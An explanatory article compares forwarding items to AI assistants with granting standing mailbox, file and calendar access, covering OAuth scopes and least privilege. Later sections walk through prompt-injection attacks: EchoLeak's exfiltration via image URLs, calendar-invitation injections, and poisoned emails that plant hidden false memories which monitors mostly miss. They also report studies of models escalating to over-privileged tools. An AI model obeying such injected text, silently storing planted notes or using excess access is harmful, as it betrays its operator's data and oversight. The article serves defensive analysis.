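# Forwarding items to an AI assistant or giving it standing access to your data

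## Two ways an assistant gets a person's data

An AI assistant can get data from a person's email, files or calendar in two ways. In a push design, also called operator-curated input, the person selects particular items and sends them to the assistant, for example by forwarding an email. In a pull design, also called ambient data access, the person gives the assistant permission to read a whole mailbox, file store or calendar, and the assistant fetches what the task requires. The operator here is the person who directs the assistant and whose data is involved, although some AI companies use the word for the business that deploys a model.

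An AI assistant is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Apart from what it learned in training, the model works only from its context window, the text it can process at one time. The window holds the operator's request, the conversation so far, the vendor's standing instructions and any documents. Ordinary software around the model gives it tools, which are actions such as searching the web, running a program or sending a message. The model calls a tool by writing a request in a set format. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the context window, and the model then either calls another tool or answers. An assistant is agentic if it can repeat this loop many times without waiting for a human. A connector is software that lets the assistant read or change data in another service, such as a mail provider.

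A model processes an email in its context window in much the same way whether a person forwarded it or a connector fetched it. The two designs differ in who or what put the email there, and in what other data could have arrived the same way.

The case for pull is that an assistant becomes more useful as it gets more and better data. Privacy International, a campaign group, accepts this in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, its analysis of an earlier OpenAI agent. But the group worries that this will tempt companies to make data controls easier to click past.

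### An invoice dispute

As an illustration with made-up figures, a small business owner has 40,000 messages in their mailbox. Another 50 arrive each day, and the assistant could usefully help with 5 of them. A supplier has billed the owner for a full order, although part of it never arrived. Six messages are relevant to the dispute: the quotation, the order, a note from the delivery company about missing boxes, the invoice, and two replies from the supplier's accounts department.

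Under a push design, the owner first searches the mailbox for the supplier's name and finds five of the six messages. The sixth, the delivery company's note, has a different sender and subject line, so the owner has to remember that it exists. The owner forwards all six to the assistant and asks for a reply disputing the charge. The assistant's software places them in the context window, and the model compares the invoice with the order and the delivery note and drafts a reply. The owner corrects the draft and sends it from the usual mail program. If the assistant lacks something, such as the payment terms the two firms agreed last year, it can only ask the owner for it. Afterwards, copies of the six messages remain in the conversation's history, and the assistant still has no access to the mailbox.

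In a pull design, the first step happened earlier, perhaps months earlier and for another purpose. The owner clicked "connect" and approved the permissions listed on the mail provider's consent screen (OAuth scopes, such as "read all mail"). The provider then issued a token, a string of characters that works like a key, and the assistant's vendor stored it. Now the owner only has to ask whether the invoice is right. The model requests a search for the supplier's name, and the connector returns, say, 30 messages. One of them mentions the delivery company, so the model requests a second search and finds the note the owner had forgotten. It drafts the reply and, if its permissions allow, sends it once the owner agrees. The token keeps working after the dispute ends. A permission that stays valid after the task it was given for is called a standing grant.

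An always-on assistant can start sooner because each new message sets off a run. On the morning the invoice arrives, the model checks it against the order, and the owner first learns of the problem from a notification with a draft attached. To do this, the assistant has to process all 50 of the day's messages, including the 45 the owner doesn't need help with.

In the pull version, the model read 31 messages but had access to 40,000, and to 40,050 a day later. In the push version, it read six messages and had access only to those six. The quality of the reply depends on what the model read, but the damage that a mistake or an attacker could do depends much more on what it had access to.

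### The range of designs

Real products mix the two, and some arrangements fall between them. The table is ordered roughly by how closely the operator controls individual items, from most closely to least.

| Design | Who chooses the item | When the assistant reads it | How long access lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paste or upload | The operator, item by item | When the operator submits it | No access to the source; the copy stays as long as the conversation does |
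| Forwarding to the assistant's own address | The operator, message by message | When the message arrives at that address | No access to the mailbox; the forwarded copy stays |
| File picker | The operator, from a list of files | After the choice, and in some services again later | One reading, or the chosen file until the operator withdraws it |
| Grant for one task | The assistant, inside limits that the operator set | While the task runs | Until the task ends or the permission expires |
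| Standing search on demand | The assistant, by searching the whole source | When a request calls for it | Until somebody revokes the grant |
| Runs triggered by each new message | The sender, by writing to the operator | On arrival, with no request from the operator | Until somebody revokes the grant |
| Copy of the source indexed in advance | The syncing software takes everything in its scope; a search later selects passages | Before any question, and again at each refresh | Until somebody disconnects the source and the vendor deletes the copy |

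Pasting, forwarding and the file picker are push designs. Standing search, triggered runs and copying data in advance are pull designs. Access granted for a single task combines the two, since the assistant does the searching but the operator sets the limits beforehand.

A product's label can mislead about where the product falls in this range. If the owner writes a mail rule that forwards everything from the supplier, the supplier decides what the assistant reads, even though the arrangement still looks like forwarding. Copying the assistant in on a live thread has a milder form of the same effect, because anyone who replies to all adds to its input. If any new email in the mailbox triggers the assistant, a stranger who has the owner's email address can start a run.

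### Fetching live and copying in advance

An assistant can read a whole source live or from an index, and the two methods are easy to confuse because the operator types the same question in either case. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), published in June for business customers, distinguishes between what the company calls apps and sync apps.

When a question calls for it, an app's connector queries the source live, such as a Google Drive folder, and passes only the relevant snippets to the model, not the full file. OpenAI keeps no long-term copy or search index of the source. It treats the snippets like anything else typed into the chat and keeps them for as long as the customer's retention settings allow.

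A sync app copies data before any search takes place. After approval, it reads all the content in its scope, splits it into chunks, and computes an embedding for each chunk. An embedding is a list of numbers that places passages of similar meaning close together, so a later search can match on meaning as well as exact words. OpenAI stores both the index and the extracted chunks, encrypted. An hourly pass then picks up new, changed and deleted files and any change in who may open them. This improves search but creates a second copy of the data, which can lag behind the original. If the owner deletes a contract just after one pass, the index may still return passages from it until the next.

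The two versions also differ in who gives consent. In the self-service version, each user authorises an account, and the index covers only files that user may already open. In the administrator-managed version, one administrator signs in with privileged credentials, and the software indexes a workspace-wide collection and records who may see what. Employees can start asking questions immediately, but they have no part in the decision to index their files, which makes this design the least like an operator forwarding six emails.

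Live fetching relies on a standing grant, though it can look like a push design because no data moves until somebody asks. OpenAI keeps a refresh token for each user's app and uses it to obtain short-lived access tokens whenever a call needs one. The company encrypts these credentials and keeps them out of the model's context window, so an attacker who misleads the model has little chance of extracting them. However, a misled model can still use them through the connector. Live fetching limits how many copies of the data exist, but it doesn't narrow the permission to access that data.

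### Instructions hidden in content

All of these designs can bring other people's text into the context window. A language model may act on that text, which a mail program only has to display.

The reason is that the assistant's software joins the owner's request, the vendor's instructions and the supplier's email into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably tell from that sequence which instructions to follow. Following instructions is what makes them useful, but they may follow a stranger's along with the operator's. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in an email, web page or document that the assistant is likely to read, and the model treats them as part of its job. Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection"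 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs commands that somebody typed into a form.

An injected instruction can only do harm with the powers that the assistant already has. Willison singled out three which together let an attacker steal data, and named the combination the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data,
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control,
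- a way to communicate outward, such as sending a message or loading a web address.

Exfiltration is moving private data to a place where an attacker can read it. To do this through an assistant, the attacker needs the assistant to have access to private data, to read untrusted content that can carry the attacker's instructions, and to have a way to send data out.

The owner's pull assistant can get all three from a single connector. The mailbox is private data, any of the day's 50 messages may be hostile, and permission to send mail lets the assistant send data out. Willison gives a comparable case from GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. One GitHub connector could read public comments that anyone might have written, read private code, and publish changes that others could see.

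The push design weakens the combination mainly by limiting the private data to the six messages and whatever the conversation or the assistant's memory already holds. The supplier's emails are still untrusted content, and the assistant may still have web access.

Willison thought there was a "very good chance" that a model of mid-2025 would follow a plainly worded instruction on a web page, but stressed that the same attack can fail on one run and succeed on the next. Success rates also vary with the model and the attack. Reported cases in real products are firmer evidence. Willison listed 17 from April 2023 to June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which data could leave. This kind of fix contains the theft but leaves the model just as likely to follow malicious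 instructions, so adding another outward channel can bring the problem back.

### Dots and Muse

Two consumer assistants that launched in September 2026 have brought the pull design, in its always-on form, to a large public.

On 8 September, Meta released Muse, which Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud, and the service started in the United States with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Three weeks later, Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026) announced a small-business version that works in the background, which would suit the owner with the disputed invoice.

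OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents". Each dot has its own cloud computer and, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), works across the apps its operator chooses to connect. OpenAI's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), puts the number of available apps above 4,000. In late October, Voorhees (2026) reported in *OpenAI Adds iCloud Calendar and Mail Plugins and Dot Texting* that ChatGPT had gained links to Apple's mail and calendar services. A dot also starts with context from ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, so it has some personal data before anyone connects a mailbox. The operator can pause a dot at any time.

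These products pull data so that they can offer help the operator wouldn't know to ask for. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a television the operator bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the operator approves. The operator would not have forwarded the receipt without knowing the price had dropped. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026), a self-declared sceptic about agents, reports setting up a dot, typing in nothing further, and starting to get notifications that Ortiz found amazing. This is one reporter's impression, but a push design could not have sent those notifications without further input.

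CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported on 22 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. A day later, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) relayed a statement by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that about 25% of the people who had created a Muse were using it daily. That is roughly 2.5 million daily users out of 10 million. Zuckerberg also said that connecting email or calendars was among the popular uses, but neither figure shows how many mailboxes people have connected.

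OpenAI first offered dots on a plan that costs at least $100 a month. On 2 December it extended them to the $20 plan and to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) compares the move to the $20 plan with Muse's free tier. According to OpenAI, dots have been available by default in eligible ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces since 18 November, unless an administrator opts out.

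Neither product requires its operator to grant full standing access. Axios reported that Muse users can allow reading without writing and can limit a permission to one task, service or period. A separate system called Sentinel decides whether to allow the actions Muse proposes. OpenAI plans to give each dot its own email address. Ortiz expects operators to forward it single threads they want help with, and Keverenge describes copying a dot on a scheduling thread so that it can find a time for everyone. An operator who connected no accounts and only forwarded mail to that address would be using a dot as a push assistant.

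## What a grant of read access permits

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They called this the principle of least privilege and compared it to the military rule of need-to-know. Their main reason was that a program with little authority can do little damage when something goes wrong. The rule applies to what a program can do, so an assistant with read access to 40,000 messages breaks it even on a day when it opens only six.

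The rule is hard to apply to general-purpose assistants. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) point out in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that a fixed set of permissions large enough for all of an assistant's tasks will often exceed what any one task needs. In their example, a user connects a coding assistant to GitHub with an older type of access token. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one project, but the token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every project the user can open. A narrower token would be enough for the summary, but the next task might be to fix a failing build, which means writing code. Ordinary software has the same problem. They cite one vendor's finding that accounts in cloud systems used 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more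 permissions than they needed.

Excess authority can do harm even when the program that holds it works as designed. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, described a compiler (a program that translates source code into runnable form) on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive its debugging output. One user gave the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it wrote the debugging output over the billing records. The compiler acted on authority from both the system's managers and the user, and had no way to specify which authority applied to which file. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

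An assistant with access to a mailbox is in a similar position. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) treats prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which untrusted content causes an assistant to act with its user's authority. The supplier in the invoice dispute can't open the owner's mailbox, but the supplier's text reaches a model that can. The mail provider checks only that the token is valid, regardless of whose words prompted the request.

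### Choosing an item as a way of granting it

Hardy's answer to the compiler problem was the capability, a reference to one object that programs cannot forge and that carries permission to use the object. In a capability system, the user would pass the compiler an open file instead of typing its name, so a user who couldn't open the billing file couldn't pass it. Identifying the file and granting access to it become a single act, which writers on capabilities call designation as authorization.

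Most people have uploaded files to web pages many times without thinking of it as security. When a page asks for an upload, the browser opens a window that lists the files on the computer. Because the browser draws that window, the page receives only the file the person picks, without getting access to the rest of the list. Picking the file also grants permission to read it, so the browser doesn't need to ask separately.

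*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the idea from files to cameras, location and other resources. Phones and computers at the time mostly relied on permission lists that people accepted at installation, or on pop-up questions that interrupted people, who learned to click through them. In the proposed design, an app leaves space in its window for a button that the operating system supplies and controls. The app cannot press the button itself. When a person presses the camera button, the system treats the press as both a request to take a photo and permission to use the camera for it.

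Forwarding an email works the same way. By choosing to forward an invoice, the owner gives the assistant that invoice and nothing else in the mailbox, with no consent screen and no token to revoke later. The owner can still share more than intended, since forwarded messages often include attachments and long chains of quoted replies. The forwarded text also remains untrusted.

### From consent screen to stored token

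A connector usually gets its authority through OAuth, a protocol that lets one service act for a person in another without learning the person's password. For a mailbox, it works like this:

1. The assistant's vendor registers with the mail provider and declares which scopes the connector will ask for.
2. The owner clicks "connect". The browser moves to the provider's own site, where the owner signs in and sees a short description of each scope.
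3. If the owner approves, the provider sends the browser back to the vendor with a one-time code, and the vendor's server exchanges the code for tokens.
4. An access token opens the mailbox for a short time. A refresh token, if the vendor asked for one, gets new access tokens without troubling the owner again.
5. From then on, the connector attaches an access token to each request, and the provider checks that the token's scopes allow it.

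Microsoft's access tokens last about an hour. According to *Outlook Semantic MCP*, Unique's documentation for its Outlook connector, the connector requests permission for refresh tokens because users would otherwise have to sign in again whenever an access token expired, which would interrupt background syncing. An assistant that works overnight needs refresh tokens for the same reason. The refresh token turns an approval that the owner gave for one invoice into standing access.

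The fifth step doesn't refer to a task. The provider can tell that a request counts as reading mail, but it has no record of the dispute and can't tell when it ends. The owner does have some control in the second step. In May 2025, Google began letting people who install certain add-ons accept some scopes and refuse others, where previously they had to authorise the whole list (Google, 2025). This helps an owner who wants to share mail but keep the calendar private. The owner still can't grant only part of a scope, though, and the scopes for mail are broad.

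### What the mail and file scopes cover

The table sets out the main scopes for reading Gmail and Google Drive, along with two of Microsoft's mail permissions.

| Permission | Items within reach | What an app may do |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail add-on scope for the open message | The open message and the rest of its thread, temporarily | Read |
| gmail.metadata | Every message | See labels and headers, but not bodies |
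| gmail.readonly | Every message, and the mail settings | Read |
| gmail.modify | Every message | Read, write and send, but not delete permanently |
| Microsoft Mail.ReadBasic, for a signed-in user | Every message in that user's mailbox | See everything except bodies, previews and attachments |
| Microsoft Mail.Read, application form | Every mailbox in the organisation | Read |
| drive.file | Files the person has used with the app | Read, edit, create and delete |
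| drive.readonly | Every file | Read and download |

Google lists no scope that limits an app to reading mail from one label, sender or period. An app can get access to a single thread, but only in a special case. Google's *Scopes*, a guide for developers of add-ons that run inside services such as Gmail, describes temporary access to the open message and the others in its thread. The user selects the message by opening it, much as in a file picker, and the short-lived token works for no other mail. An add-on that needs to search has to ask for gmail.readonly. The temporary scope is of little use to an assistant that runs in its vendor's cloud while the owner is asleep, because no message is open.

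An owner would also struggle to tell the two scopes apart on a consent screen. The one-thread scope appears as "View your email messages when the add-on is running", and the whole-mailbox scope as "View your email messages and settings". The first description omits the scope's main protection, the limit to a single thread.

Microsoft's delegated permissions let an app act for one signed-in person, while its application permissions let the app act without one. According to the Microsoft text that Merill reproduces in *Mail.ReadBasic*, that permission excludes message bodies and attachments, so an assistant could use it to see that the supplier had written but not what the invoice said. Application permissions give the broadest access. Affinity, a software vendor, tells its enterprise customers that the application form of Mail.Read lets its product read mail in all mailboxes with nobody signed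 in.

Unlike Gmail, Google Drive has a general scope for individual items. Under drive.file, an app can open "only the specific Google Drive files you use with this app". Google recommends this scope and requires only basic verification for apps that use it. It classes drive.readonly as restricted, the category with the strictest checks. With the Google Picker, the owner can choose a contract from a list and let the app open it. The app can open it again later, because per-file access lasts until the owner deauthorises the app. An owner who picks one new file a week will have given the app standing access to 52 files by the end of the year, but not to the rest of the drive.

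Drive's per-file scope lets an app change and delete files, but only a few of them, while its read-only scope lets an app read every file without changing any. An owner who mainly fears exposure should prefer the per-file scope, and one who mainly fears damage might prefer the read-only scope.

### When no permission is the smallest

This difficulty occurs throughout both companies' catalogues. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026), an October study, analysed the tables Google and Microsoft publish to show which scopes authorise which operations. It covered 23,852 methods across 517 Google APIs (the interfaces through which programs call a service) and 22,305 entries for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services.

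Xu compares scopes by the operations they authorise. If M(s) is the set of operations that scope s authorises, then s is no larger than t when t allows everything s does, or M(s) ⊆ M(t). A grant F may combine several scopes, and its authority A(F) is the union of their sets. If T is the set of operations a task requires, the grant is sufficient for the task when T ⊆ A(F). A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant's authority is a proper subset of its own. Least privilege gives a single answer only when every minimal grant has the same authority. Otherwise, there are minimal grants that each allow something the other doesn't, and we can't choose between them using the definition alone.

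Among the tasks that Xu generated from the structure of the tables, this happened in 3.2% of the Google cases and 29.8% to 33.3% of the Microsoft ones. One of the Google cases was reading the details of a project in BigQuery, a database service. BigQuery's own scope allows 286 methods, 144 of which change something. A broader read-only scope allows 565 methods, and Xu still counts 61 of them as changing something. An app that needs to edit a message in a Teams channel could hold a minimal permission that allows 6 operations or another that allows 265. Google's lower rate is consistent with its finer-grained scopes, so a company can reduce the problem by adding intermediate permissions.

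The rates describe the published tables, since Xu did not observe which tasks real assistants perform. A more basic limit for mailboxes is that the method counts kinds of operation, not how many items each one reaches. Reading mail is the same operation in a mailbox of 40 messages as in one of 40,000, so an owner could grant the provably smallest scope and still give the assistant access to every message.

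The invoice dispute gives an idea of how much that leaves out. The task needs six messages, and the Gmail scope that allows a search reaches 40,000, or about 6,700 for each one needed. Suppose the owner settles the dispute in a day and gets round to revoking the token a year later. If one message within reach for one day counts as one message-day, the task needs 6. The token reaches 40,000 messages on the first day and 50 more each day after that:

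365 × 40,000 + 50 × (0 + 1 + … + 364) = 17,921,500 message-days

That is nearly three million times what the task needed. Forwarded copies also persist, so if the owner keeps a conversation containing six forwarded messages for the year, the exposure is 2,190 message-days. The pull design still exposes about 8,000 times as much.

The measure is crude. It treats a newsletter and a password-reset link alike, and it counts what the assistant could read, although the model read only 31 messages. It still distinguishes shortening access from narrowing it. Revoking the token on the first evening would cut the total from 17.9 million to 40,000, but the ratio would remain 6,700 to one during the task, when the model is reading the supplier's text.

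### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

A broad grant would matter less if models used only the part of it that a task required. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) tested this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a task and six tools that could each complete it, three of which had more authority than necessary. To answer a question about the calendar, a model might use a tool that reads the calendar or one that opens a whole workspace, including mail and files. The researchers made the weaker tools fail at first with temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a dropped connection.

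A scenario counted as over-privileged tool use if the model used a stronger tool while it still had a weaker one left to try. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, did it in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models were much more likely to do it after weaker tools failed. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably prevent the problem. It cut one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

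One simple remedy is to tell the model how powerful each tool is. For *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same scenarios on eight models in October, adding to each tool's description a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. Over-privileged choices fell most on Qwen3.5-397B, from 38.4% to 19.1%. As a control, the researchers added irrelevant labels about response times, which produced no meaningful drop on any model.

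However, much of the gain came from models escalating later rather than not at all. The benchmark stops counting uses of a stronger tool once a model has tried all three weaker ones, even though each of those would have worked on a second call. If every use counts, the rate for Qwen3.5-397B fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%. Labels worked better alongside an instruction to use the least privilege and retry before escalating. With both, the model finished 51.1% of scenarios without a stronger tool, up from 18.8% with neither. For five of the eight models, that figure stayed below a third even with the best combination. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated, but it usually stopped and reported the errors without retrying, so with no added help it completed only 19.9% of the tasks.

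Models seem to do better when given a list of options. When Xu gave six frontier models lists of sufficient grants and asked for the one with the least additional authority, they picked a minimal grant 99.0% of the time. Real assistants seldom get such a list. Newer models have also replaced many of those in the two tool experiments, and real tools should fail less often than ones designed to fail on the first call. Still, restraint varied so much between models, and dropped so easily after an error, that an operator shouldn't rely on it in place of a narrow grant. Forwarding mail avoids this risk because it gives the assistant no mail tool to misuse.

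### Connectors that change after approval

A developer can still change a connector after an owner approves it. *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, by the security company PromptArmor, tracked 2,517 already-live connectors on the two assistants from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found changes in 931 of them (37%). In July, the Russian security site SecurityLab published Antipov (2026), *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?*, under a headline that presented this as a change in the permissions of a third of connectors.

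That overstates the finding, because the 37% also includes changes such as reworded tool descriptions and new input fields. Changes in permissions were much rarer. Connectors requested 86 new OAuth scopes, and 21 previously read-only connectors gained tools to create, edit or delete content. Slack's connector went from 1 scope to 34, Brex's gained 16 and Dropbox's went from none to 8. If the company counted all scopes the same way, these three connectors account for 57 of the 86.

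The number of scopes doesn't show everything a connector can do, because it can add tools that use already approved scopes without asking the owner again. If it needs another scope, it has to send the owner back to a consent screen, because OAuth fixes a token's scopes when the provider issues it. The Google Drive connector grew from 35 tools to 47, and some of the new ones can delete, share and overwrite files. PromptArmor found that changes rarely came with a notice or a new request for consent. The company sells connector monitoring, so it has an incentive to overstate the problem, but the individual counts in its report are more measured than the report's title.

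Microsoft has since made a change of this kind on a large scale, which it announced in its release notes of 1 December. Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026) reported that connectors from Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, to outside services can now create, change and delete content, which they could previously only read. Copilot asks before each change by default, but a user can choose "Always allow" for a tool, and administrators can switch connectors off. Forwarding emails carries no comparable risk, because it grants no access that could later be expanded.

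### Tasks whose needs nobody knows in advance

Least privilege depends on somebody being able to say what the job requires, which is often realistic for ordinary software. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) explains that an app usually has a fixed set of purposes, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and others can check that list against the code. An assistant's purpose, however, depends on what the operator types and can change with the next message.

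Some requests still make clear what access the assistant needs. If a programmer asks an assistant to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, the assistant only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. But if the programmer then asks for a summary, the assistant may discover that issue 745 depends on another issue. It would then need to read both to write a useful summary, and nobody could have listed the second one beforehand.

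The delivery company's note, which the owner of the disputed invoice had forgotten, was an item of this sort. Limiting permission to the supplier's messages would have seemed sensible but would have excluded the evidence about the missing boxes. Always-on assistants make the problem harder, since a dot looking for price drops can't tell which receipt it needs until it has looked through them.

Some of the extra access in a standing grant is useful, but the assistant needs it only while searching. To write the reply, it needs just the six relevant messages. Systems that compute a narrower grant for each task try to use this difference, but an ordinary mail token keeps all 40,000 messages readable throughout.

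## How hostile text reaches the assistant

An attacker can't use an assistant's permissions without getting instructions to the model and having the model follow them. The attacker has to deliver text to a place the assistant can read, the assistant's software has to load that text into the context window, and the model has to obey it. A hijack, as the word is used below, needs all of these. The expected number in a year is a product:

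hijacks per year = messages per year × share that are hostile × share of the hostile ones that the assistant reads × share of those that the model obeys

Forwarding items and giving the assistant standing access differ most in how much hostile text the assistant reads. Whether it follows instructions in that text depends mainly on the model, though the way a message arrives may also have an effect.

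### Delivery

Anyone who knows the owner's email address can put a message in the mailbox, and under a pull design the assistant can then read it. Spam filters remove some hostile mail, but they mostly look for bulk senders and dangerous links, so they can miss an injected instruction written as a paragraph of ordinary prose. Calendars are similarly exposed, because many services display an invitation before the recipient has answered it. An attacker can also put hostile text in a shared document.

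Under a push design, a hostile email in the mailbox reaches the assistant only if the owner forwards it. But attackers have ways around this. If an assistant has its own email address, as OpenAI plans for dots, anyone who learns the address could write to the assistant directly unless the service rejects mail from strangers. An automatic forwarding rule can also pass on a hostile email without the owner deciding to send it. And an attacker who replies to an existing thread can get text into a message that the owner forwards for a good reason.

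Hostile text may also come from a known sender. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes an October report by the security company Adversa AI about tests at OpenAI. In simulated environments, some injected instructions made an agent pursue the attacker's goal and copy the instructions into its email replies, files and Slack posts. If this happened outside a simulation, the supplier's assistant could send the owner a hostile reply from the supplier's real address, in the existing thread. A rule that allows messages from known senders would let the reply through, and most people would too.

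### EchoLeak

The best-known attack on a pull design is EchoLeak, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711). Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, described it in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers. It was a zero-click attack, meaning it worked without the victim opening a message, following a link or approving anything.

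The attacker first emailed an employee. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but it didn't flag the email, which read like advice to the employee and never mentioned Copilot. The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question about work. To answer, Copilot searched the employee's mail and files for passages close in meaning to the question. The attacker had written the email to touch on many subjects an employee might ask about, so the search was likely to return part of it.

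The context window now held the attacker's text alongside confidential material that Copilot had fetched for the same answer. The model followed the attacker's instructions, picked out sensitive information and put it in a web address in its reply. Copilot was supposed to remove outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in certain formats. The address was for an image, so the employee's browser requested it automatically, and the request contained the data. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but those included Microsoft services that could forward a request to the attacker's server.

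Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and said it had affected no customers. Aim Labs had demonstrated the whole chain, so the case is good evidence that such an attack was possible in a widely used product, but it doesn't show how often attackers try.

Cross writes that Copilot processed the email "during background operations", but in Aim Labs' account, the employee's own question triggered the search. Aim Labs' account is worse for pull, because it means an assistant with standing access can be open to a zero-click attack even if it searches only when asked. The employee chooses the question but doesn't control which messages the search returns. With a push design, the attack would have required the employee to hand over the attacker's email together with the confidential files.

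The attacker still had to guess what the employee would ask. In the invoice dispute, the search would find a hostile email only if it mentioned the supplier or something close to it. An always-on assistant checks each new message, so the attacker doesn't even have to guess.

### Calendar invitations

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need*, sent users of Google's Gemini calendar invitations with instructions in the titles. When a user asked what was on the calendar, Gemini read those titles along with the real appointments. The researchers got Gemini to delete events, start a video call and operate lights and shutters in a connected home. Some of the instructions took effect only after the user's next reply, when the request no longer seemed connected to the invitation. Google added defences after the researchers reported the attacks.

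In January 2026, the security company Miggo reported another attack of this kind. An invitation's description contained instructions for Gemini to summarise the user's private meetings and write the summary into a new event, which the attacker could have seen in many workplaces. Gemini followed the instructions only when the user asked an ordinary question about the day's schedule. Google has since blocked this attack too.

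These attacks depended on the assistant reading the whole calendar to answer a question about any part of it. Few people would think to forward a calendar invitation to an assistant, and someone who did would probably send one rather than the whole week's.

### Background runs and planted memories

The employee in the EchoLeak case was present when Copilot answered, but an always-on assistant also reads mail while its operator is away. Many assistants keep a memory of notes from earlier sessions, so an email that plants a false note can affect an assistant's behaviour long after the assistant read the email.

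Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested how well this works. They distinguish foreground runs, in which a user asks the agent to do something such as check the inbox, from background runs, which a timer starts according to instructions the user wrote earlier. In each test, they sent a hostile email through a real mail server to an inbox that also held harmless messages. After the agent read the mail, they asked it a natural question related to the false memory in a separate session. For the owner of the disputed invoice, the false memory might be that the supplier has changed its bank details.

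An attack counted as a success only if the agent stored the false memory, gave the user no sign of it, and later behaved as the attacker wanted. The researchers trained a model to write the emails by rehearsing against a simulated agent, then tried it on 56 new cases, with one email per case and no chance to adjust. The main results were:

| Agent and model | Background run | Foreground run |
|---|---|---|
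| OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, with GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| An agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

Five kinds of handwritten attack, mostly instructions for the agent to save something quietly, failed every time on both models. An owner who tries a few obvious injections and sees them fail would therefore learn very little about how the model handles a well-prepared one.

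The gap between background and foreground has a different cause for each model. GPT-5.4 stored the false memory about equally often in the background (96.4%) and the foreground (94.6%), but the user was more likely to notice in the foreground. Sonnet 4.6 stored it less often in the foreground, when a user had asked for the run (51.8%), than in the background (73.2%).

Users could see only the agent's written replies, not its reasoning or tool calls, and the memory was in files or a database that people seldom open. Users see even less of a background run, because the agent may send a message only if some condition holds, such as the arrival of an urgent email. One weaker model, MiniMax-M2.5, stored the false memory in 98.2% of foreground cases but often revealed its reasoning in the reply, which cut the attack's success rate to 21.4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a more disciplined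 agent makes an attack harder to notice.

They then asked the agent in the foreground prompt to list what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the attack success rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, or one case in 56. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the request mostly exposed the attack rather than preventing it, and a real user would have had to read the list and delete the note. The request helped less with Sonnet 4.6, where 23.2% of attacks still succeeded. Automatic defences did poorly. A detector that inspected incoming emails missed 91.59% of the hostile ones, and a monitor that reviewed the agent's full record of actions missed 93.46% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40.38% on the Claude agent.

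These success rates apply to a specialised attack that has already reached the inbox. The researchers also started with 200 candidate cases and kept the 108 in which a false memory, inserted directly, changed the behaviour of an agent running GPT-5.4. That selection raises the final figures somewhat, especially for GPT-5.4, and newer models may resist the attack better. These problems affect the comparison between background and foreground less, because the same emails went through both.

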